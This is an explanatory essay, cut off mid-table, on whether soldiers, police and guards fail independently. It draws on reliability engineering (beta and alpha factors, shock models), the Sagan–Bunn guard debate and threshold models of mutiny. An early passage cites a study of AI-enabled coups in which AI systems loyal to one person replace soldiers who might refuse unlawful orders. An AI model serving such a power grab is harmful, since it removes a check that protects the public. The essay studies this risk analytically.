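# Do Human Security Forces Fail Independently of One Another?

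## What would it mean for a security force to fail independently?

Armies, police forces, militias and guards use or threaten violence on someone's orders. These security forces fail when their members shoot the wrong people by mistake, ignore an order, go home, or kill civilians because a superior told them to. According to a common view, human forces fail piecemeal because their members differ from one another, while machines running the same software fail together. Whether this is true of human forces affects how much harm one malfunction can do and what stops a ruler from turning soldiers on the population. The evidence comes from reliability engineering, the sociology of collective behaviour, and the history of mutinies, routs and massacres.

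Scharre (2016) stated this view precisely in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study of weapons that select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Markoff (2016), in the *New York Times* article *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre had helped to establish United States policy on such weapons. Scharre grants that people make mistakes and that a single mistake can kill many. But people differ, and several of them in the same situation may reach quite different conclusions. Scharre therefore thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield will make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way". Human diversity gives a force some built-in resilience against mass failure, whereas a software flaw in one weapon probably exists in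 every identical weapon.

Scharre makes this claim about one sort of error, "unintended engagements", which is the US Department of Defense's term for uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Scharre compares weapons that need a person's approval for each target with weapons that do not. The study is limited to safety and leaves out legal and moral responsibility, and Scharre mentions only in passing that humans also commit deliberate atrocities. The argument does not cover soldiers who refuse to fight, armies that dissolve, or police who fire on a crowd because they were ordered to. It also relies on reasoning about human nature, with no data on how often people err together.

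Even for targeting errors, Scharre's own material suggests that differences between people don't always make their failures independent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as a missile, and the human operator accepted the classification. An Army investigation criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". That habit came from a culture the operators shared, so their individual differences gave little protection against it. People did limit the damage, because they could see that something had gone wrong and stop firing, but this benefit of supervision doesn't depend on the supervisors thinking differently from one another.

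*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. They need armed personnel, civil servants and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. People's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers, and soldiers could no longer provide that check if machines loyal to one person replaced them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic intends for its AI model, draws on the same idea. A passage from it, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares the model with a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

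None of this is a claim that soldiers refuse independently of one another, and parts of *AI-Enabled Coups* suggest that they don't. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Coups also often succeed by looking inevitable, which discourages opposition. A soldier who acts on what he expects the rest of the army to do is not deciding independently.

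### Four kinds of failure

Judging whether a security force has failed requires a definition of failure. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses the US Department of Defense's definition, under which a system fails when it loses its intended function or cannot perform as its makers intended. This works well enough for a missile battery, but for a battalion it leaves open whose intention counts, since a battalion that shoots demonstrators on command has performed as its commander intended.

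| Kind of failure | What happens | For the ruler | For the commander | For civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken action | A unit tries to follow its orders and hits the wrong target | Failure | Failure | Failure, if they are the ones hit |
| Refusal | A unit does not carry out an order, openly or by evasion | Failure | Failure, unless the commander leads the refusal | Rescue or abandonment, depending on the order |
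| Collapse | The force can no longer act as an organised body | Failure | Failure | Loss of protection, or release from an oppressor |
| Wrongful obedience | A unit carries out an order that it should have refused | Success, at least at first | Success on the order's own terms | Failure |

Troops may refuse in many ways, such as by aiming high or arriving late. Mutineers disobey openly and together but stay in the force, while deserters leave it without permission. Defectors go further by withdrawing their support from the ruler or joining the ruler's opponents.

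Any unit that receives an unlawful order must fail either the ruler, by refusing, or the civilians, by obeying. If refusals are rare and scattered, most units are wrongly obeying. The claim that soldiers "fail one at a time" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which failure is meant. If it means that soldiers rarely refuse together, it reassures a ruler but should alarm everyone else.

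The case of Stanislav Petrov, which Scharre recounts, shows how much depends on the standard used to judge failure. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. Doctrine required Petrov, the officer on duty, to report an attack to higher headquarters. He judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, but he had still refused to follow doctrine. Diversity helps only where several people must act, and here the outcome depended on which officer was on duty.

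### Dice, battalions and the failure distribution

Units fail independently if knowing that one has failed doesn't help you predict whether another will. Suppose you roll ten dice, one for each of ten units, and a six means that the unit fails. If one die shows a six, the chance of a six on any other is still one in six, so the chance that two given dice both show a six is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36.

Now suppose that somebody throws a single die for all ten units. Each unit still fails one time in six, but the units always fail together. A case between these extremes matters more for armies. Suppose somebody tosses a coin before throwing the dice. If it lands heads, the day is good and no unit can fail. If it lands tails, the day is bad and each unit has a one in three chance of failing, on a separate throw. Each unit's average chance of failure is again one in six.

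A failure distribution gives the probabilities that none, one, several or all units of a force fail on a given occasion. The average number of failures is the same in all three cases, about 1.7 out of ten, but the distributions are very different:

| Units that fail | Ten separate dice | One die for all | Good and bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 83% | 51% |
| One | 32% | 0 | 4% |
| Two to nine | 52% | 0 | 45% |
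| All ten | 1 in 60 million | 17% | 1 in 118,000 |

Correlation measures how strongly two units tend to fail together. If each fails with probability p, and both fail with probability q, the correlation is (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)). It is 0 for separate dice and 1 for the single die. It is 0.2 with good and bad days, because a failure in one unit means the day is bad, which raises the chance that any other unit fails from one in six to one in three.

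Units that do not influence one another can still fail together, because they share the same circumstances. Statisticians call such failures conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the circumstances, learning that one unit has failed does not change the odds that another will. Suppose a force has a hundred battalions, and in an ordinary month each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing orders. In one month out of a hundred, when pay has stopped and the war looks lost, each has a 90 per cent chance. In both kinds of month, each battalion decides on its own. An analyst who knows only the long-run average, just under 2 per cent, and assumes full independence will put the chance that at least half the force refuses in the same month at far less than one in a trillion trillion. The true chance is about one in a hundred, because that is how often the bad month occurs.

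The argument from human diversity is weakest here. Diversity means that people have different chances of failing, but it doesn't make their failures independent, since very different people will all run from the same fire. Diversity does help when people respond to the same condition in opposite ways, so that a crisis which breaks one battalion leaves another steady. But Scharre's wording also sets a high bar, since a force can fail as a whole without anyone failing in precisely the same way. A ruler still loses the army if some soldiers hide, some go home and some aim over the heads of the crowd.

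Independence does not always protect the population. If each of ten units has a 90 per cent chance of obeying an order to fire on civilians, and each decides alone, nine will obey on average. Suppose instead that each has a 50 per cent chance of obeying. A ruler who needs at least three units will get them about 95 per cent of the time, while a ruler who needs at least eight will get them about 5 per cent of the time. If all ten always made the same choice, either ruler would succeed half the time. Independent refusals are therefore a good defence against repression that requires most of an army, but a poor one against a coup that requires only a small part of it. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep the others from intervening. Refusal would be a better check on that kind of coup if refusals were correlated.

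### How failures become linked

A shared cause is an event or condition that acts on many units at once. Scharre uses the engineers' term "common-mode failure" for the resulting failure and gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut off grid power and set off a tsunami that disabled twelve of the thirteen backup generators. The designers had counted on the generators to work when the grid failed. In a human force, the shared cause may be hunger, unpaid wages, defeat or a habit learned in training.

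Armies use training to make people alike. UNIDIR reproduces political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of two schools of thought about accidents. The more optimistic school, high reliability theory, recommends a culture that encourages "uniform and appropriate responses" among operators. But responses can be uniform without being appropriate. Good training makes each person less likely to err, but when the trained response is wrong for the situation, many people will make the same mistake.

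In contagion, by contrast, one unit's failure makes another's more likely. A company may see its neighbour leave the line and conclude that its own flank is open, or hear that a regiment has refused to fire and decide that refusing is safe. When a few failures spread this way to many units, the result is a cascade. Unlike a shared cause, contagion takes time and requires some contact between units, even if only through rumour.

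The remaining link is a shared order. It could count as a shared cause, but somebody chooses an order, directs it and can withdraw it, and command systems exist to make many units do the same thing at the same time. Shared orders are the obvious route to wrongful obedience on a large scale, because leaders can tell every unit to do the same wrong thing with a single decision. Scharre points out that people can ignore orders that make no sense, such as a radio message telling them to attack friendly forces. But an order to clear a square by gunfire makes sense to those who receive it, so they would need some other reason to refuse. Shared orders can also stop failures. After the Tornado incident, the Army kept its Patriot systems on standby to prevent automatic firing.

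### What would count as evidence

A famous collapse or act of conscience is weak evidence about whether units fail independently, because historians write about the days when forces failed and seldom about the days when nothing happened. A fair test would count how many units failed on each of many occasions, including quiet ones. If units fail independently, the counts should cluster around the average. For n units, each with failure probability p, the variance of the count, a measure of its spread, is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the average correlation between pairs of units. With a thousand soldiers and a correlation of only 0.01, too small to notice in any two of them, the variance is about eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. Claims about "thousands of humans" are therefore very sensitive to weak correlations between them.

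The best evidence for independence would be units that faced the same order under the same conditions, where some obeyed, others refused, and nobody could predict a unit's choice from what its neighbours did. A split alone would not be enough. If the units that refused all came from one region, or had all gone without pay, then a shared cause affected part of the force. The answer also depends on whether we compare soldiers or companies, because soldiers within a company may stand or run together while companies a hundred miles apart act independently.

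Any pattern in which one failure helps predict the next would count against independence, and the details can show which link is at work. Failures that begin at the same time in units with no contact suggest a shared cause. If failure spreads by contagion, units should fail soon after they hear of a failure elsewhere, and isolated units should hold out longer. If the conduct starts when a command arrives and stops when a superior cancels it, the order is the likely link. Real cases will often mix these links, since a lost battle can weaken every unit and also start the rumours that make them fail.

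A short record without mass failures is only weak evidence that soldiers fail independently. An observer who watched the force of a hundred battalions for five years would have a 55 per cent chance of never seeing a bad month. In that case the observer would see only scattered refusals, and might well conclude that soldiers fail one at a time.

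## How do engineers measure failures that share a cause?

Engineers who design nuclear plants and airliners rely on backups, so they need to know how often a part and its backup will fail together. The simplest method is to multiply their individual failure rates. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. If the circuits don't affect each other, two will both fail one time in a hundred, and adding a third cuts the chance of having no brakes to one in a thousand. By this arithmetic, a designer can reach almost any level of safety by adding enough mediocre parts.

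Accidents showed that multiplying the failure rates of redundant systems is unsafe when one cause can disable them all. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, who was using a candle to look for air leaks, started a fire in the electrical cables that disabled several safety systems along with their backups. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped because they were taking in the same volcanic ash. Multiplying the failure rates of four good jet engines gives a number so small that no airline should ever see this happen. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, discusses the 747 case. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a DC-10 airliner that lost all its redundant hydraulic lines at once.

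*Redundancy Killers* (Yellman, 1998) divides pairs of failures into those that are unrelated, those in which one failure causes the other (cascading failures), and those that share an external cause. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities gives the correct probability of joint failure only when every pair is unrelated. Engineers built the models described here mainly for common causes, and contagion between units needs different models.

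Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have found that when a plant has a lapse, much of the risk often comes from a higher chance of common-cause failure. If the lapse could have affected every redundant part in a system, they adjust the probability that the parts will fail together. An analyst of armies could reason in the same way. If one battalion refuses orders because its pay has stopped, the analyst should raise the estimated probability that each other unpaid battalion will refuse too.

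### The beta factor

In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a correction that needs only one extra number. Suppose each unit fails with probability Q. The beta factor, β, is the share of those failures that come from causes which disable every unit at once. All other failures strike units separately. The chance that all m units fail is then approximately:

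βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^m

Q is 0.1 for Bendor's brakes. Suppose that one failure in ten has a shared cause, so β is also 0.1. Two circuits then fail together 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 1 per cent that multiplication gives. Three circuits fail together 1.1 per cent of the time, about eleven times the 0.1 per cent that multiplication gives. Adding more circuits can never bring the rate below 1 per cent, because the shared cause makes all of them fail that often.

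The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit and that β stays the same however many units there are. These assumptions suit a flaw in every copy of a program, but they are crude for most machinery. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants for the NRC. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives counts that add up to 405 such events from 1997 to 2020, of which only 69 disabled every unit in the group. Armies probably have many partial failures too, since a crisis that breaks some battalions often leaves others in working order.

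### The alpha factors

The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures, and it is now one of the two standard choices in nuclear risk assessment. Analysts first decide which components belong together. According to the NRC, a common-cause group usually consists of components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, which analysts think could well fail for the same reason. They then go through the record of failure events and count how many components each one disabled. If n_k events disabled exactly k of the m components in a group, then:

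α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

So α₁ is the share of events in which one component failed alone, and α₂ is the share in which exactly two failed together. These are shares of events, and one more step turns them into probabilities. Let E be the chance that some failure event, of any size, happens on a given occasion. An event that disables k of m similar units will include any particular unit with probability k/m. Each unit's total chance of failure is therefore Q = E(α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m)/m. Solving for E and multiplying by α_k gives the chance that exactly k units fail:

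P(exactly k of m fail) = mQα_k / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m)

For electric pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0107, which means that in a group of two, about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. Suppose, for illustration, that each pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail once in a million attempts. The formula puts the chance at about 1 in 47,000, so a shared cause behind about 1 per cent of failure events makes the double failure about 21 times more likely.

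The formula assumes that the units in a group are interchangeable, that at most one failure event happens per occasion, and that past proportions will hold in future. It does not require the analyst to know why the units failed together. Plant operators objected that the risk assessed for a finding about one cause, such as the environment, should not include the risk from unrelated causes, such as bad design. The NRC and the laboratory responded by developing separate alpha factors for each type of cause.

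For the same pumps, α₂ is 0.0152 when the cause lies in design or manufacture, 0.0194 when it is human error, and 0.0347 when it is environmental, such as heat or debris. Across components in general, the starting estimates for internal faults such as wear are about half the overall figure, while those for environmental causes are two to three times higher than the overall figure. This is because wear mostly disables one component at a time, whereas a harsh environment tends to affect every component in it. We might reasonably expect something similar of soldiers, where exhaustion or private conscience would mostly remove one soldier at a time, and hunger or unpaid wages would remove many. But nobody has sorted a comparable record of refusals by cause.

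### Shock models

Alpha factors summarise how many units fail together without describing the process that makes them do so. The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin described such a process in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (1967). In their model, shocks arrive at random times, and each kind of shock destroys a particular set of units. Two units need three kinds. One kind destroys only the first unit and arrives at rate λ₁, another destroys only the second at rate λ₂, and a third destroys both at rate λ₁₂. The chance that the first unit survives past time s and the second past time t is:

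exp[−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t)]

The correlation between the two lifetimes is λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂), which is the share of all shocks that hit both units. This assumes that different kinds of shock arrive independently, that their rates never change, and that a shock always destroys every unit it hits. The model is very flexible, but it needs a separate rate for every possible set of units. Twenty units would require 1,048,575 rates, far more than anyone could estimate from any record.

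The engineer William Vesely published a simpler related model, the binomial failure rate model, in 1977. Each shock reaches every unit, and each unit then fails independently with the same probability r. The chance that a shock disables exactly k of m units is C(m, k) r^k (1 − r)^(m − k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from m. Units can also fail on their own between shocks. The statistician Corwin Atwood later added a lethal shock that always disables every unit. If all the shocks are lethal, the model becomes the beta-factor model.

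The binomial version assumes that once a shock arrives, the units don't influence one another. This is the same conditional independence as in the dice example with good and bad days, and it simplifies the calculation. It is also the assumption soldiers are most likely to violate, because they can see or hear what other units are doing.

### Twenty battalions

Suppose a ruler has twenty battalions, and each refuses an order with probability 0.05, so that on average one refuses. If they refuse independently, the chance that ten or more refuse is about 1 in 90 million.

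Now suppose that on 3 per cent of occasions a shock, such as a lost war or months without pay, raises each battalion's chance of refusal to 0.9. To keep the average at 0.05, the chance on other occasions must be (0.05 − 0.03 × 0.9)/0.97, or about 0.024. With or without a shock, each battalion still decides independently of the others.

| Battalions that refuse | Independent | With shocks |
|---|---|---|
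| None | 36% | 60% |
| One | 38% | 29% |
| Two to nine | 26% | 8% |
| Ten or more | 1 in 90 million | 3% |

The chance of ten or more refusals is now about 3 in 100. Nearly all of that chance comes from the shocks, because ten battalions would refuse on an ordinary occasion only about once in 120 billion times. Yet on most occasions the force looks more reliable than one whose battalions refuse independently. No battalion refuses on 60 per cent of occasions, and when there is a refusal, only one battalion refuses about three-quarters of the time.

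The correlation formula used for the dice applies here too, with p = 0.05 and q as the chance that two given battalions both refuse:

q = 0.03 × 0.9² + 0.97 × 0.024² ≈ 0.0248

(q − p²) / [p(1 − p)] = (0.0248 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 ≈ 0.47

If a ruler learns that one battalion has refused, the chance that any other given battalion has also refused rises from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 2.

These inputs are all illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If shocks were as rare as the bad months in the hundred-battalion example, the chance of ten or more refusals would fall to about 1 in 100. In effect, the model turns a question about battalions into one about how often severe crises occur and how many units each affects.

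Even an accurate correlation would not determine how often all the battalions refuse together. In this example, all twenty refuse on about 1 in 270 occasions, because a few usually stay loyal even in a crisis. A beta-factor model with the same average and the same correlation would give about 1 in 40. The difference matters a great deal to a ruler who could survive with two loyal battalions in the capital.

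### Guards who know about one another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to add guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Much of the argument depends on what Sagan calls a "translation problem" between machines and organisations. Backup components in a machine are usually inanimate and unaware of each other, while guards know that other guards are there.

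Sagan first considers failures in which one unit disables all the others, using aircraft engines as an example. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines. If, for illustration, each engine fails on one flight in a hundred, a plane with one engine is lost on 1 per cent of flights, a plane with two on 0.8 per cent, with three on 1.2 per cent and with four on 1.6 per cent. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

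This is worse than anything in the beta-factor model, where an extra unit may be useless but never does harm. In a guard force, the counterpart of the burning engine is an insider who helps the attackers, and every new guard could be one. In Yellman's terms, the burning engine is a cascading failure, while the ash that stopped the 747 was a common external cause. Keeping units apart helps against cascading failures, such as a fire or a traitor, but not against a common external cause, such as a pay shortage that affects every guard.

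Sagan's next mechanism is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. The last is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Four managers at the company that made the booster rockets had supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds when an official reminded them that a second rubber seal was there to hold if the first one leaked, but the cold had weakened both. A ruler could make the same mistake by giving an order that one division may well refuse, assuming that a second will carry it out.

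Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards are not like redundant machine parts, but showed how much Sagan's result depends on the way shirking is modelled. In Sagan's version a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If the force fails only when every guard fails, the three versions give these figures for the force as a whole:

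| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are either useless or almost perfect, depending on an untested assumption. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find that guards beyond the first handful are useless. There were no public data on the strength of any of these effects. All three columns also multiply the guards' chances of failure, so they account for laziness but not for the whole force running away at once.

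Guards at some American plants had described such a day to the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. They thought attackers would hopelessly outgun them, and said they would probably run and expected their colleagues to do the same. Bunn drew the opposite lesson from Sagan's, arguing that guards who believed their side could win would be more likely to stay and fight. If so, a larger force could make each guard more reliable. But the guards' answers also show that their decisions are linked, because each guard's chance of standing firm depends on what that guard expects the others to do. Beta and alpha factors don't represent those expectations.

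Bunn also doubted that one insider would cause a large force to fail. If three attackers faced five guards, a traitor among the guards could decide the outcome, but among twenty guards he would make little difference. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, as the custodians of nuclear weapons do. But hurried expansion may mean weaker background checks, shorter training and exhausting overtime, which are themselves shared causes of failure because they affect many guards at once.

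*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argued that an article in the journal had overstated redundancy's pitfalls, and Ghaffarzadegan identifies that article as Sagan's. George Apostolakis questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy, since a single guard may be unable to do the whole job. The same objection applies to armies. If stopping a crowd takes all eight battalions, none is redundant, and one refusal is enough to defeat the operation.

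Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation. Managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to supervise those guards stays fixed. As the force grows, the share of infiltrators rises, and security improves for a while before falling. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltrators, while overcompensation caused no reversal by itself. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the rules from Sagan's hypotheses, the results show that Sagan's argument is coherent but are not evidence that real guard forces behave this way.

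Bunn and Sagan later worked together on insiders. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a Stanford University panel, Sagan recalled that their exchange had made them realise how little good empirical work existed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database of guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry, where guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts. This makes it hard to treat guards as a purely protective layer, but without knowing what share of the staff were guards, we can't tell whether they stole more often than other employees.

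### Anticipation, bargaining and the shortage of crises

Nuclear operators test standby pumps on a schedule, whether or not they expect the pumps to start. Rulers don't test battalions this way. A ruler who suspects that a battalion will refuse an order may keep it in barracks, send a more trusted one, or drop the order. The record therefore leaves out many refusals that would have happened, probably including the most predictable ones. This may make troops look more obedient than they are. It may also make their refusals look more independent than they are, because a ruler who can see a shared grievance coming will avoid giving orders while it lasts.

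Soldiers also differ from pumps in that they bargain. A battalion may refuse an order because its pay is late and return to duty once the money arrives, or the threat of refusal may be enough to get it paid. The size of a shock to a human force depends partly on how the ruler responds, so an estimate made under a generous ruler may be wrong for one who has run out of money.

Orders need separate treatment. Ma and colleagues point out that when the failure of one digital control system disables many components, analysts should map that dependence explicitly instead of relying on the usual common-cause numbers. A headquarters that orders twenty battalions to fire on a crowd creates a similar dependence. An analyst would need to trace who receives the order and who can countermand it, rather than rely on a correlation estimated from past refusals.

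An analyst can still count how many units failed on each occasion, separate the causes, and avoid multiplying probabilities without evidence that the units are independent. Estimating the probabilities is much harder. Suppose the twenty battalions face one test a year for thirty years, and a shock occurs in one of those years. That gives 600 observations of battalions but only thirty observations of whether a shock occurred. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly chance of a shock would run from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 6. With a correlation of 0.47 between battalions, observing twenty of them gives about as much information on the average rate of refusal as observing two independent ones would.

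Nuclear analysts have a milder form of this problem. The yearly number of common-cause events in the NRC's database fell from about 33 in 1997–2001 to about 3 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that they may have to find a new method because there are so few events. The analysts begin with a prior, an estimate based on wider experience, and adjust it as data come in. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), only five plants had more than one of a certain kind of steam-driven pump, and those plants had recorded no common-cause failures in fifteen years, so the final estimates were the same as the prior or close to it.

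Someone studying a single army would often be in that position, without a well-tested prior. Combining data from many armies would supply more crises but also mix forces that may fail in different ways. Failure estimates vary widely even among machines. Ma and colleagues report that the starting estimates for strainers, which filter debris from water, are two to three times higher than the generic ones, while those for pumps are 40 to 70 per cent lower. Conscript infantry, riot police and a presidential guard could easily differ by as much.

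Exercises might fill part of the gap. Bunn suggested staging mock attacks on nuclear sites, with both sides using weapons like those in laser tag, to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. But the defenders know that nobody will die, and knowing that they are being watched may suppress the shirking that Sagan described. An exercise that tested whether soldiers would fire on their fellow citizens would be even harder to design.

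## How can a few refusals turn into a general refusal?

Sociologists and economists have modelled groups in which each person's choice depends on what the others do or are expected to do, as it does among the guards at nuclear sites. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where what a person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have already acted. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

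Granovetter mostly discusses riots, but also mentions strikes, rumours and people who want to leave a dull lecture. Refusing an order fits the same pattern, because a commander can easily punish one soldier who won't fire but will struggle to punish a regiment. A soldier's threshold depends on fear as well as conviction, so one who hates the ruler but is terrified of prison may have the same threshold as one who has no politics and isn't easily frightened.

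Suppose that a hundred soldiers receive an order to fire on a crowd, and each has a threshold, the number of others he must see refuse before he will refuse too. One soldier has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The soldier with a threshold of 0 refuses whatever the others do. The soldier with a threshold of 1 sees this and refuses too. Two refusals are enough for the soldier with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all hundred have refused.

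If the soldier whose threshold is 1 is replaced by one whose threshold is 2, the first soldier still refuses, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the other ninety-nine fire. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference no survey of morale could detect. A historian might well call one company mutinous and the other loyal, although they differ by one man. Granovetter concluded from the version with rioters that it is hazardous to infer what a group's members wanted from what the group did.

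The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of soldiers whose thresholds are x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have refused by step t. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r, because at that point nobody else's threshold has been met.

### Diversity can make a cascade more likely

A perfectly even spread of thresholds is unusual, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a group of 100 and changed only the spread. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the number of people who ended up acting rose slowly to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100.

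When everybody needs to see about twenty-five others act first, nobody starts. When these thresholds vary more, a few people will go first and enough others have thresholds low enough to follow them. This is a problem for Scharre's argument that human diversity protects a force against mass failure, because here the more diverse force fails as a whole. Increasing the diversity even further helps a little, since the number who act then falls slowly towards fifty.

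The same curve shows how a shared cause can combine with contagion. With a standard deviation of 10, about one soldier in a hundred refuses. If a shared grievance led fourteen soldiers to refuse at once, some would lose their nerve and the number would fall again, but if fifteen refused, nearly everyone would join them. The economist Thomas Schelling developed a similar model at about the same time, and according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that a group may have several levels at which it can settle. A force can therefore stay at a low level of refusal for years even though a high level is also possible.

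Chance also affects how many soldiers act. Suppose an army forms companies of a hundred by drawing soldiers at random from a population whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99. Granovetter calculated that about half of such groups will have at most one person who acts, usually because nobody in them has a threshold of 0. The chance that all hundred act is only about 2.7 per cent. If the companies have no contact, they fail independently, even though the soldiers within each company depend heavily on one another.

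Friendships also affect who joins. Granovetter imagines a person with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd where 48 of a hundred people have acted. If friends count double, and fifteen of this person's twenty friends have acted, the share he perceives is 52.5 per cent, and he joins. But when Granovetter's team added friendships to the group whose thresholds ran from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter, because a full riot in that group depended on each person who joined prompting the next. Comradeship could therefore start a mutiny or prevent one, depending on who knows whom.

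The model applies only if people respond to one another. In an example Granovetter borrows from Max Weber, people in a street all open their umbrellas because it has started to rain, not because others have opened theirs. If nearly every threshold is either 0 or 100 per cent, other people's conduct hardly matters and the model adds nothing. Soldiers who all run from the same artillery barrage may likewise be reacting to the barrage rather than to one another.

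Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had monthly records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier inferred each woman's threshold from the order of adoption in 18 villages, linked the thresholds to personal characteristics, and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. His method did far better than standard ones when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. Some of the characteristics could not have been measured beforehand. A similar test on soldiers would need a record of the order in which they refused, which seldom exists for a mutiny that lasts only an afternoon.

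### Why collapse surprises the people inside it

Granovetter noticed that people may misjudge how many others have acted, especially when those others keep quiet about it. The economist Timur Kuran made concealment central in *Now Out of Never*, a 1991 article on the East European revolutions of 1989. Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference from the one they express in public, and calls the gap between them preference falsification. Hiding one's views causes psychological discomfort, while revealing them risks punishment. That risk falls as open opposition grows, and a person's threshold is the level of opposition at which the discomfort of pretending begins to outweigh the risk.

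Suppose ten officers all praise the ruler at dinner. If ordered to shoot, one would refuse regardless of the others, two would refuse after seeing two refusals, and the remaining seven would refuse after seeing three, four and so on up to nine. Only the first officer would refuse. Then police beat the cousin of one of the two officers who needed to see two refusals, and he now needs to see only one. If the order comes, all ten will now refuse, because each refusal is enough to bring about the next. Nobody else can see that this officer has changed, and he has no reason to think it matters, because he doesn't know how many refusals his colleagues need to see. Neither the ruler's spies nor the officers could forecast the result.

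After a ruler falls, people who had hidden their opposition speak freely about it, and people who had been content have reasons to pretend they were opposed too. This makes the fall look inevitable. Kuran's theory is therefore a reason to distrust memoirs and interviews from after a revolution, which are often the main evidence about why soldiers refused. The theory is also hard to test, because an analyst can always suppose that there was hidden discontent.

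### Obeying because others will obey

Granovetter's rioters respond to what others have already done, but a soldier with a few seconds to decide may have to respond to what he expects others to do. The political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu modelled this problem in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (2018). In their model, when protest is weak, the ruler will survive whatever any soldier does, and soldiers know it. Once protest is strong enough that it could bring the ruler down, the outcome depends on how many of them carry out the order to repress it.

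Lupu described the soldier's position in plain terms in OpenGlobalRights' *Following orders*. A soldier who refuses while his unit fires may be next before the firing line. A soldier who fires while his unit refuses may face trial under a new government, if the protesters don't reach him first. These numbers, invented for illustration, put a value on each outcome:

| | Others obey, ruler survives | Others refuse, ruler falls |
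|---|---|---|
| Soldier obeys | 0 (keeps his post) | −4 (stands trial) |
| Soldier refuses | −8 (faces execution) | 0 (goes free) |

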